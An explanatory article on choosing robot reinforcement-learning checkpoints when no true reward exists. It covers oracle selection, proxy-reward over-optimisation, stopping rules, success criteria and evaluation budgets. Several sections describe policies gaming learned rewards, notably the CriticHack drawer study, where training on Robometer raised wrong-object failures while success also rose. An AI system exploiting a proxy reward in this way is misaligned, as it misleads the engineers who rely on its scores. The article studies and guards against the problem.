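# Choosing robot reinforcement-learning checkpoints without a true reward, and what human monitoring of training requires

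## The problem: which saved policy to run when nothing measures success

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A robot attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the *reward*, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's controller to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The controller, called the *policy*, is a learned function, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles) into actions. One attempt at the task from start to finish is a *rollout*, which many papers call an episode.

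The policy changes throughout training, so engineers save copies of it, called *checkpoints*, at intervals. When training ends, the robot can load only one of them, and the newest may well be worse than one from the middle of the run.

The direct way to choose a checkpoint is to write down what counts as having done the task, run every checkpoint many times, and compare *success rates*, the share of rollouts that meet the criterion. In practice, no team can run that many trials for every checkpoint. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026), a paper on ranking checkpoints without running them, is motivated by the burden of testing each candidate in the real world. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), an account of lessons from a robot-learning competition at the ICRA 2026 conference, reports that teams had only a few chances a day to test on the real robot. (VLAs are vision-language-action models, policies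 that take camera images and a written instruction.) Finding the checkpoint that will work best on the robot "remains an open problem", according to the same paper.

Success is easy to measure in simulation because the simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a few lines of code can check whether the requested drawer is open. That check is a *true reward*, or ground-truth reward, which measures what the designers want. A physical robot has cameras and joint sensors, but none of them directly measures whether a drawer is open. Even a reward for lifting an object off a table requires the object's height, which is hard to obtain from images. Researchers therefore train on a *proxy reward*, a substitute signal that often comes from another learned model.

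### Training, selecting, reporting

People use a reward for three separate jobs. In training, the algorithm uses the reward after every rollout to adjust the policy. In selection, someone uses it to compare checkpoints and keep one. In reporting, someone uses it to state how well the chosen policy does the task.

Most research on learned rewards concerns training, which is reasonable because training requires thousands of scores and no one wants to supply them by hand. But researchers can remove the true reward from training and still use it to select a policy and report results. The claim that the robot learned without a hand-written reward is then true only of the training algorithm, because the researchers still used the true reward to choose which policy to present.

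*Oracle selection* means picking the best checkpoint using a true reward that would not be available in deployment. The invented numbers below illustrate its effect for five checkpoints of a drawer-opening policy, in order of age. *Validation loss* is the policy's error on recorded demonstrations that the engineers kept out of training, so lower is better.

| Checkpoint | Success rate | Mean proxy reward | Validation loss |
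|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| B | 50% | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| C | 80% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| D | 70% | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| E | 40% | 0.7 | 0.14 |

Oracle selection picks C, and the paper reports 80% success. An engineer who has only the proxy reward picks E and gets 40%. The difference of 40 percentage points is the *selection regret*, the success rate lost by not choosing the best available checkpoint. From C to E the proxy keeps rising while success halves, which is known as *over-optimisation*. *CriticHack* (2026) documents a real case in which training on some learned visual rewards produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true reward.

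*Rank correlation* measures how well two whole orderings agree, from -1 (reversed) to +1 (identical). In the table, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.3 for the proxy reward and exactly 0 for validation loss. Validation loss still picks C and so has zero regret, but with five candidates a useless signal will pick the best one a fifth of the time. A selection method should be tested on both regret and rank correlation, over many runs, before anyone trusts it.

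Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also tends to overestimate its success rate. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, and an engineer runs each one twenty times and keeps the highest scorer. Its score will average about 67%, by luck alone. An unbiased estimate requires fresh rollouts of the chosen checkpoint.

### RoboCLIP: the case that states the problem

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few papers that openly report using the true reward to select checkpoints. Its aim was to train a robot policy from a single description of the task, either a sentence or a video, with no hand-written reward.

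The proxy reward comes from S3D, a video-and-language model trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with text descriptions. The collection contains no robot manipulation. S3D converts a video or a sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that videos and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

1. The system records 128 observations of the rollout, thins them to 32 frames, crops them to the size S3D expects, and encodes the result as a vector z_v.
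2. It encodes the task description, for instance "robot closing green drawer", as a vector z_d. If the description is a demonstration video, the video encoder does this step.
3. The reward is zero at every time step before the last. At the last step, T, it is the scalar product of the two vectors: r(T) = z_d · z_v, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

The policy receives one number at the end of each rollout, for how closely the whole video resembles the description. Sontakke and colleagues train on that number with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates the policy from its own recent rollouts. They train for a fixed number of steps, then pick the model that scores best on the true task reward.

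r(T) is a similarity score, and no particular value of it means that the drawer is closed. The algorithm can use it to compare how closely rollouts resemble the description, which may be enough to learn from. Checking whether a checkpoint works requires a separate measure of success, which in RoboCLIP came from the simulator.

All of the experiments ran in simulation, on Meta-World (a suite of robot-arm tasks) and Franka Kitchen (an arm in a kitchen with a kettle and cabinets). The initial training used RoboCLIP's score without the true reward, but model selection and evaluation both used the true reward. In the kitchen tasks, for example, the reported score rises as the kettle or cabinet door nears its goal position. In the experiments with language descriptions, a later phase of training also used the true reward directly. The policy read the simulator's state, and only the reward calculation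 used images. Moving to hardware would therefore mean replacing the policy's inputs as well as the selection rule.

Sontakke and colleagues list the selection rule among their limitations. They write that no true reward function is available in a real-world setup and that "a human must monitor the progress of the agent". They leave the matter for future work. In the quoted sentence, they don't specify what the human should watch, how often, or how to use a judgement of progress to choose among checkpoints.

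The main finding is that policies trained on the RoboCLIP reward did two to three times better than two imitation-learning baselines before any further training. That finding stands if every method in the comparison used the same selection rule. However, the absolute scores describe the best checkpoint in a run, so someone with a physical robot should expect that score minus a selection regret that nobody measured.

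### Whether later work answered it

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with RoboCLIP, trained a reward model to predict how far a task has progressed in a video. The reward model was then used to improve policies on a pair of real, low-cost Koch arms. Over five tasks, about an hour of practice per task raised the average success rate from 12% to 68%.

A human supervisor was present throughout training. The supervisor told the system when a rollout had succeeded, which triggered a bonus reward and ended the rollout, and then put the objects back. Zhang and colleagues considered having the reward model declare success whenever its output passed a threshold, but rejected this because the range of outputs varies between unseen tasks. Training again ran for a fixed 50,000 steps. ReWiND thus replaced the simulator's true reward with a person's judgment, which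 it used for training. It gives no rule for choosing among the policies from a run.

An hour of training, or 50,000 steps, produced about two hundred versions of the policy. The system trained each new version while the previous one collected the next rollout, and a full rollout lasted 250 steps. Testing every version twenty times would take 4,000 rollouts. At 30 actions a second, that is more than nine hours of robot motion if every rollout runs to its time limit, not counting the time to reset objects such as a cup or a towel.

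The same paper also provides evidence on whether RoboCLIP's own reward could have selected checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues took videos from various points in a policy's training on 17 Meta-World tasks, sorted them into failures, near-successes and successes, and checked whether each reward model ranked the groups correctly. RoboCLIP's rank correlation with the correct order was 0.00, against 0.82 for ReWiND. They also tested whether rewards rise over the course of a successful demonstration, and RoboCLIP scored close to zero both in simulation and on real-robot videos. The second test is a bit unfair to RoboCLIP, because its reward was designed to score whole rollouts. The ordering test is much closer to what selection requires, and it suggests that RoboCLIP's score would have been a poor way to pick a checkpoint without the true reward. The RoboCLIP paper's own check on Meta-World was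 more favourable, finding that the score for a task correlated best with the true reward when it used the correct text description, but this is a weaker property than separating a near-success from a success.

A year later, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026, again including Jesse Zhang and Bıyık) used a learned model to provide the success signal. On a real arm, the model ended each rollout once it classified it as a success, and people only reset the scene. The success rate on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. Training therefore no longer needs a person to judge success, at least for tasks like these. How far such video models can be trusted in general is a separate question.

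How to select a checkpoint is less settled. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues trained policies for an SO-101 arm from recorded data, tried three settings of one training parameter for each reward, and reported the best-performing checkpoint over 30,000 steps. Identifying the best checkpoint requires comparing its results with those of the others. This is normal in research that compares reward models, but for an engineer putting a robot into service, making that comparison is the whole problem, and *RACE* and the competition account, both from the same year, still treat it as unsolved.

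### Running a checkpoint or training it further

The best checkpoint also depends on whether an engineer will run it as it is, which papers call zero-shot use, or train it further.

In RoboCLIP, the policy sometimes approached the object but failed to finish harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup and opening a faucet. These checkpoints have poor success rates, even though they had already learned most of the behavior the tasks required. Sontakke and colleagues then trained them further on one demonstration that included the robot's actions, and report complete success, with rewards about 200% higher.

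Low success is not always so harmless. On real robot arms, Zhang and colleagues found that a policy's initial performance strongly indicated how well it would learn a new task. They also found that their method did not help a policy that confidently did the wrong thing, because unlearning takes a long time. Two checkpoints with the same 10% success rate can therefore be very different starting points if one usually stops short of the right object and the other confidently goes to the wrong one. Further training can also be unstable. RoboCLIP reports instability in some runs after the switch from the similarity score to the task reward, and suggests that the difference in scale between the two may be the cause.

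Success rate is the right measure for choosing a checkpoint that will run without further training. If a checkpoint will be trained further, someone should look at how it fails. After that training, they have to choose again among the new run's checkpoints.

### The order of the job

Without a true reward, choosing a checkpoint requires a series of decisions that starts before training, whereas in simulation it takes one line of code.

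Someone first has to define success in writing. In RoboCLIP's cabinet task, the demonstration opened a hinged door with a twirl of the wrist. The trained policy copied the twirl and missed the handle, but still opened the door by pushing near the hinge. Without a written criterion, a supervisor might pass that rollout one day and fail it another. This is also the time to test the learned reward against rollouts whose outcome is known.

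Next, while the policy trains, people watch rollouts, log failures, and make *interventions*, in which a person takes control from the policy or stops the robot. The engineers then cut the checkpoints down to a shortlist, using signals that need little or no robot time, such as validation loss. They test the shortlist on the hardware, where they finally measure the success rate, for a handful of candidates instead of two hundred. They deploy the checkpoint that performs best and keep the previous one so that they can roll back to it.

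## Why a fixed number of training steps is a weak rule

A team can skip most of this work by fixing the length of training in advance and using the final policy. This requires no true reward and no extra robot time. Many research projects, including ReWiND and RoboCLIP, do something close to this.

A fixed number of training steps is a weak rule because the best checkpoint comes at different steps in different runs. The best step depends on the quality of the proxy reward, how fast the policy changes, chance variation between checkpoints, and whether someone plans to train the policy further.

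### Over-optimisation has a peak, and the peak moves

A learned proxy reward is most reliable on behaviour that resembles its training data. In the usual course of training, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a higher score goes along with better behaviour at first, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards behaviour that the proxy's training data barely covered. A high score there may mean very little.

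Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge quality throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the true reward. They used this score to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained a language model against each proxy with PPO, which RoboCLIP also uses, and tracked the gold reward.

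They plotted the gold reward against how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and not against training steps. Their measure was the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two policies give every output the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the reinforcement-learning runs well:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

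R is the gold reward gained since training began, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The constant a sets how fast the policy improves, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

The peak follows from a little calculus. The slope of R is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the gold reward is highest at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

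The slope only decreases as d grows, so there is one peak, and its height is b times the distance at which it occurs.

Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every size of proxy model, while b fell smoothly as the proxy got larger. Two runs that differ only in proxy quality can therefore have the same a but different values of b. The table uses invented values, with a = 1 in both columns.

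| Distance d from the starting policy | Gold reward, b = 1/4 | Gold reward, b = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.5 (peak) |
| 20.1 | 5.0 (peak) | 0 |
| 54.6 | 0 | −18.2 |

Raising b by a third moves the peak from about 20 to about 7.4. If a team learned to stop at 20 with the better proxy and kept that number after switching to the worse one, its final policy would be no better than the one it started from.

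Stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor. A run that stops at 7.4 when the peak is at 20 still keeps about three quarters of the peak gain. For any a and b, a run that stops at x times the best distance keeps a share x(1 − log x) of the peak gain. Stopping at half the best distance therefore keeps 85%, while stopping at twice the best distance keeps 61%.

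Some errors in a proxy do not make the gold reward peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus well-behaved random noise, the gold reward ends up lower than the proxy predicts but keeps rising with it. They attribute the decline mostly to the proxy failing on outputs unlike its training data. Noise in the reward is therefore a weaker reason to stop early than a policy producing behaviour absent from the reward's training data.

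### Equal steps are not equal distances

Even with the same proxy, the right number of training steps can differ between policies because they move away from their starting points at different rates. In the runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one had moved less after the same number of steps. The gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy needed more steps to reach its peak.

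Training settings also affect how fast the policy moves away from its starting point. Engineers often add a KL penalty, which subtracts reward as that distance grows. In these experiments the gold reward depended only on the distance reached, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. Still, a team that changes the penalty but keeps its old step count will probably stop at a different distance without meaning to.

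Within one algorithm, stopping at a fixed d would be better than stopping at a fixed number of steps, and an engineer can estimate d from the policy's own action probabilities. But Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different algorithms. When they replaced reinforcement learning with drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, a different formula fitted, d(a − bd), and the same improvement took far less KL divergence. A policy can also change in ways that increase d but affect neither the proxy reward nor the true one.

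The bigger obstacle is that a and b come from gold scores, so a team with no true reward can measure d but can't calculate where the peak is.

The exact shape of the curve is also less certain than its rise and fall. Gao and colleagues note that their formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. It fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. More data did help, but an engineer who has collected a few hundred extra robot videos for a reward model cannot look up how much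 longer to train.

Updating the reward model during training moves the peak again. Suppose a team retrains the reward model k times at equal distances. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward should become d(a − b log d + b log k), which peaks k times farther out. With a = 1 and b = 1/4, four rounds would move the peak from 20 to 80.

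Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested repeated reward-model retraining with a small language model, using 6,000 PPO steps in each round. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but for most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Retraining the reward model therefore allows more useful training, though less than the idealised calculation suggests, and a step count tuned for the old reward model no longer applies.

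These measurements all come from language models. The evidence from robots is more limited but consistent with them. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to predict how many steps a robot still needed to finish its task, and rewarded the robot whenever that number fell. They used a frozen copy of the model for the reward, so the proxy stayed the same while the policy changed. Training substantially raised the robot's success rate, but they observed that continuing past the peak can lower it, and they call for better stopping criteria.

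### The reward can be flat while success jumps around

Over-optimisation produces a smooth curve in Gao's experiments, but real training runs can be much rougher. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to balance on one leg. The hand-written reward had terms for following a reference motion and penalties for poor balance. The run lasted 400,000 iterations and produced hundreds of checkpoints.

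They measured success in a different simulator from the one used for training. A rollout counted as a clean hold only if the standing foot never hopped (even slightly, to avoid a fall), the raised foot never touched down, and the robot stayed upright and close to the reference motion.

The training reward levelled off once the policy had learned to follow the motions. After that, it had essentially no correlation with clean holds, and success varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints. The best checkpoint, at step 262,000, was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward.

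This failure differs from over-optimisation because the proxy hardly moved. An engineer watching the reward curve would have concluded that training had finished and that any late checkpoint would do. Choosing a better fixed length wouldn't have solved the problem, because moving the stopping point by one checkpoint could replace a good policy with a poor one. There is also little reason to expect step 262,000 to be special in a second run with a different random seed.

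Zhou and colleagues found the best checkpoint by testing all of them on 90 validation motions with ten different seeds of simulated sensor noise, or 900 rollouts per checkpoint. Each motion lasts about five seconds, so testing one checkpoint this way on a real robot would take 75 minutes of movement, and testing a hundred would take more than five days without a break. The method is practical in simulation, but it is a form of oracle selection.

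They properly guarded against choosing a checkpoint that had scored well by chance, by reporting results on another 90 motions that had played no part in the choice. The chosen policy held a clean stance on 89 of them without sensor noise, and in 61.8% of rollouts with it. The policy also balanced on the physical robot, but those trials were qualitative and didn't show whether a neighbouring checkpoint would have worked better.

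The swings can also distort comparisons between methods. To find out which parts of their system mattered, Zhou and colleagues removed them one at a time, retrained, and selected a new checkpoint for each variant. If they had stopped every variant at the same step, some of the differences between variants would have reflected where each run happened to be in its swings.

### Stopping too early

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* also contains a warning against stopping early out of caution. Before any reinforcement learning, Ghasemipour and colleagues trained their policies to imitate recorded demonstrations. One task used a simulated two-armed Aloha station, where the left gripper picks up a socket and the right gripper inserts a peg into it.

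Validation loss on this task was best after roughly 5,000 to 10,000 steps, but the policy did not yet have a reasonable success rate. Ghasemipour and colleagues continued training to between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, at least ten times as long, and success improved substantially even though validation loss had got worse. The usual rule would have stopped training at the earlier point, because a rising validation loss means that the policy has begun to memorise its training data.

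On their other main task, in which a robot pushes blocks around a table, the same team used the checkpoint with the best validation loss. Both policies started from the same pretrained model, but the stopping rule that worked for one task would have ruined the policy for the other. The team also had to choose separate checkpoints from this stage for the policy and the reward. The checkpoint that best imitates actions can differ from the one that best predicts the remaining steps, so a fixed number of training steps may not suit both, even within a single run.

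### An earlier checkpoint may be the better one to train further

If another round of training will follow, the highest success rate is no longer a sufficient guide. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, studied this with a measure called *pass@k*. They put the robot in one starting position, run the policy k times from there, and record whether at least one attempt succeeds. They then average over many starting positions. If q(c) is the chance of success from starting position c, pass@k is the average of

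1 − (1 − q(c))^k.

With k = 1, this is the ordinary success rate, which Sun and colleagues call *reliability*. With a large k, it measures how many starting positions the policy can succeed from at all, which they call *coverage*.

Suppose an early checkpoint succeeds half the time from every starting position, while a later one always succeeds from half of the positions and never from the other half. Both have a success rate of 50%. But with 32 attempts from each position, the early checkpoint will almost certainly succeed at least once from every position, while the later one will still succeed from only half of them. The early checkpoint is therefore the better starting point for an algorithm that learns from its own successes, because it will produce some from every position.

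Sun and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in simulated robot tasks. They trained policies by imitation on five tasks from MimicGen, and a larger vision-language-action model on 65 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa. Pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger values of k. Later checkpoints did better on average but lost the ability to succeed from some of the harder positions.

They then compared the final checkpoint of each run with an earlier one that had a similar success rate but better coverage. In one test, they collected the same number of rollouts from each, added the successful ones to the original demonstrations, and trained a new policy on the combined data.

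| Task | Starting checkpoint | Success rate after retraining | pass@32 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | Earlier | 37.1% | 88.6% |
| Threading | Final | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Mug cleanup | Earlier | 55.8% | 91.4% |
| Mug cleanup | Final | 50.2% | 86.6% |

The earlier checkpoint gained about five percentage points in success rate on both tasks. It also did better when the further training used reinforcement learning. On the kitchen tasks, it did better even when both checkpoints received identical new demonstrations, so collecting better data for itself cannot be the only reason for its advantage.

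The likely cause is overfitting. Sun and colleagues trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same task and compared their actions on held-out data. The actions first became more similar, as expected if both policies were learning the task, then diverged as each policy fitted its own demonstrations more closely.

A much earlier checkpoint with a lower success rate but better coverage overtook the selected one only on some tasks, and only with a large enough budget for further training. So the best place to stop the first stage depends partly on how long the second stage will be.

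Measuring pass@k directly requires returning every object to exactly the same position dozens of times, which is easy in a simulator but very tedious on a real table. Sun and colleagues therefore choose their earlier checkpoint using the policy's errors on held-out demonstrations, without running the robot.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

All of these results came from measuring success. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved that it is possible to stop training in time without ever seeing the true reward, if someone knows how wrong the proxy could be. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

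The argument is geometric. In a world with a finite number of states and actions, we can describe a policy by listing how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list is the policy's *occupancy measure*, and we can treat it as a point in a space with many dimensions. The policy's expected reward is the scalar product of this list and the list of rewards for each action in each state. A reward function therefore gives a direction in the space, and training moves the policy in that direction.

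The difference between a proxy and the true reward is an angle, measured after removing the parts of each reward that don't affect how policies compare. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. While the policy is inside the region, moving in the direction of the proxy also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward, which is how over-optimisation starts in this account.

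Each turn also makes the proxy rise more slowly for a given amount of movement, and the stopping rule uses this slowdown. After each update, the rule divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance that the occupancy measure has moved. Training stops the first time that

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin(θ) × size of the proxy.

Here θ is the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward, and the size of the proxy (the length of its vector) is the steepest gain possible. If the team is confident that θ is at most 10 degrees, it can keep training until the proxy's rate of increase falls to 17% of the steepest possible. At 30 degrees it has to stop at 50%. At 60 degrees it has to stop at 87%, which often means stopping almost immediately.

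The sine has a simple explanation. Suppose the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. The true reward could lie another θ degrees away on the far side, which makes a total of φ + θ. Once the total exceeds 90 degrees, some true reward that fits everything the team knows would fall with the next step. The inequality above is the same condition in a different form. (Anyone implementing the rule should follow the paper's corollary, since the inequality in its pseudocode appears to be reversed.)

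The rule guarantees that no step taken before the stopping point can reduce the true reward, whichever reward within θ of the proxy is the true one. If the proxy's rate of gain only slows down during training, the rule also picks the checkpoint with the best worst-case true reward.

The stopping rule depends entirely on θ. If the true angle is larger than the team assumed, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. If the assumed angle is too large, the guarantee still holds but training stops sooner than it needed to. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from how the team learned the reward and how much data it used, or directly from an expensive source of true reward such as expert judgement. A team with no true reward therefore can't use the rule with any confidence, but one that can get a limited number of expert judgements might be able to, at least in principle.

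The rule also needs the occupancy measure. A robot that uses cameras has too many possible states to count how often it visits each one, and Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that estimating occupancy from rollouts may take a lot of resources and give noisy results.

The rule can also sacrifice performance, because it stops training as soon as any plausible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. In the paper's experiments on small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, it prevented over-optimisation every time but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly when avoiding over-optimisation is essential, which might include training a robot that could damage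 something when it exploits its reward. For a robot sorting cups, the lost performance may well matter more than over-optimisation.

### When a fixed length is good enough

The same experiments contain the best argument for training to the end. The true reward fell from its peak in only 19.3% of them, so in the rest, stopping earlier would not have produced a better policy. The experimenters generated the proxies at random, so this figure is not an estimate of how often over-optimisation will affect robots, but it does show that the true reward doesn't always peak and then decline.

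A fixed length also has practical advantages. The team sets it before seeing any results, so nobody can extend a run because its results are disappointing or stop one early because they look good. Selecting the checkpoint takes no robot time. And because the rule ignores scores, it can't favour a checkpoint that scored well by chance, so the success rate measured afterwards is unbiased.

The number of steps also doesn't have to be exactly right. On Gao's curve, stopping 20% before or after the best distance loses only about 2% of the gain. If success has levelled off, the choice among late checkpoints hardly matters, and the last one has almost no selection regret. Sun and colleagues found that the ordinary success rate tended to favour later checkpoints, which supports training for longer when the policy will run without further training.

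These advantages count only if success has plateaued. A flat reward isn't enough, since the humanoid's reward was flat too. Someone therefore needs to have measured success at several late checkpoints in at least one run with the same task, reward model, policy size and training settings, so that the result carries over. A change to any of these is a reason to check again. The rule is also safer when the training signal is close to the true reward, as in ReWiND, where a person confirmed each success.

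If a team chose its fixed number of steps by trying several lengths in simulation and keeping the one that did best on the true reward, it used oracle selection in an earlier run. The number may still work well for the next run on the same task, but that doesn't show that the team could have found it without a true reward.

For a new task or reward model, a fixed number of training steps is more useful as a budget than as a selection rule. The team can train for the planned number of steps, save checkpoints along the way, and treat the last one as the default. Because selecting the last checkpoint takes no extra work, the team should use a more elaborate method only if there is evidence that it picks better policies.

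## Before training: write down success and test the learned reward

A team can settle the length of the run before the robot starts learning. It also has to decide what counts as success, which failures to count separately, what to save and hold back, and whether the learned reward is fit to train on. If it makes these decisions early, nobody can adjust them later to flatter a result.

### A criterion that two people would apply alike

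Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated above the table, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two called the rollout a failure and the third called it a success. A better criterion would have settled the disagreement by requiring that all the ice end up in the sink and the cup end up back on the table without tipping over.

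They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criterion and that somebody else apply it, because this makes gaps easier to spot. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), by contrast, the scorers wrote the rubric themselves, and one person scored every trial of a given task. This keeps the scores for a task consistent, which helps when comparing checkpoints, but it can't reveal an ambiguous criterion because nobody else applies it.

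A cheap test is to have two people label the same few dozen videos separately. Raw agreement can be misleading when most rollouts fail. If two people each call 10% of videos a success at random, they will still agree on 82% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 90% of the videos, kappa is only 0.44. But good agreement is possible. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded successful rollouts as high, medium or low quality, using definitions fixed beforehand, and reached a kappa of 0.85. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a second group of reviewers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts on real robots and found a discrepancy of 2.31% in the success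 labels and 6.25% across all the questions on the scoring sheet.

Teams that plan to measure success in simulation also need a good criterion, because a simulator's "true" reward is only as good as the success check someone coded. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the built-in checks of RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, with human judgements, and the two agreed on only 69.09% of rollouts. One check passed a mug lying on its side because it was close enough to the coffee dispenser. Another passed a robot that had turned the heat up when told to lower it, because the knob was still in the low range.

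Lyu and colleagues set the conditions for success from the instruction and the starting scene, before looking at the outcome. For example, if a cabinet door was already open at the start, the task of putting a cup inside doesn't require closing the door. A human judge can also set the conditions first.

### Which failures to name

A success rate treats all failures alike, but an engineer choosing a checkpoint to train further would want to know where each policy fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend a list of yes/no questions for each task, covering the steps towards success as well as collisions and other mishaps. One of their pancake-flipping policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 rollouts. The answers showed that the policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, and mostly failed at lifting the pancake afterwards.

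The list should also include doing the right action to the wrong object, which Luo, Xu and colleagues call a *wrong-object failure* in *CriticHack*. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. On the physical robot, they gave each rollout one of three labels. It was a success if the middle drawer opened by at least 6 cm, a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 2 cm beyond its marked starting position, and an "other failure" otherwise.

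These labels still count a rollout as a success if the robot opens both drawers, so Luo and colleagues also counted every rollout in which the upper drawer opened, whether or not the middle one did.

### Checkpoints, recordings and robot time

Saving a checkpoint takes some disk space but no robot time, so a team should save many more than it can test. Success can swing widely between neighbouring checkpoints, and an early one may be the best to train further. The team should also write down which checkpoints it will test regularly. Luo and colleagues trained for 40 iterations and, in one study, evaluated every tenth one, but they always reported the final policy so that their evaluations couldn't influence which policy they reported.

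The team needs to keep some demonstrations out of training to compute validation loss, and some rollouts with known outcomes to test any automatic judge. It should hold back whole recordings, because neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical. It should also leave some starting positions unused until the final test.

Robot trials take up people's time as well. According to *AutoEval* (2025), an evaluator normally has to be present throughout to supervise the robot, reset the scene and score each attempt. If a trial and its reset take three minutes, six hours of work gives 120 trials. That is enough to run six checkpoints 20 times each or to run the starting policy 120 times for the reward test described below, but the budget has to cover both.

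Anyone near the robot should be able to halt it for safety, but one named person should decide whether to end the training run. That person should use written conditions, such as a limit on wrong-object failures in the latest batch of labelled rollouts.

Those conditions shouldn't depend on the learned reward alone. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy using only the scores of a general-purpose vision-language model. The scores rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, because the vision-language model often reported success too early.

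### A failure that hides behind rising success

Luo and colleagues studied a problem in which a policy succeeds more often but also learns to do the wrong thing. This is less obvious than a policy that never succeeds, which is easy to spot if someone watches it.

Their starting policy had learned from demonstrations to open the middle drawer. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 simulated rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They trained it further with PPO for 5,040 rollouts. The reward after each rollout was the probability of success estimated by Robometer, the video model that Liang and colleagues had used to judge success on a real arm. In control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer had opened, which the simulator measured directly.

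| Reward used in training | Change in success rate | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Drawer opening (true reward) | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

There were five runs with each reward, and all five Robometer runs increased both success and wrong-object failures. Three runs with a second learned judge, RoboReward-8B, raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. Since the control runs used the same starting policy, training algorithm and number of rollouts, the learned reward must have caused the difference.

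The problem also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues loaded the simulation-trained policies onto a Franka arm without further training and ran 120 trials for each reward, plus 120 for the starting policy. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after training on the true reward. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true reward, so an engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

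### Why the reward looked accurate

The usual way to test a learned reward is to check whether it gives successes higher scores than failures. A common measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A useless reward gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

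Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's rollouts. Its AUROC was only 0.539, barely better than chance, when distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures alone.

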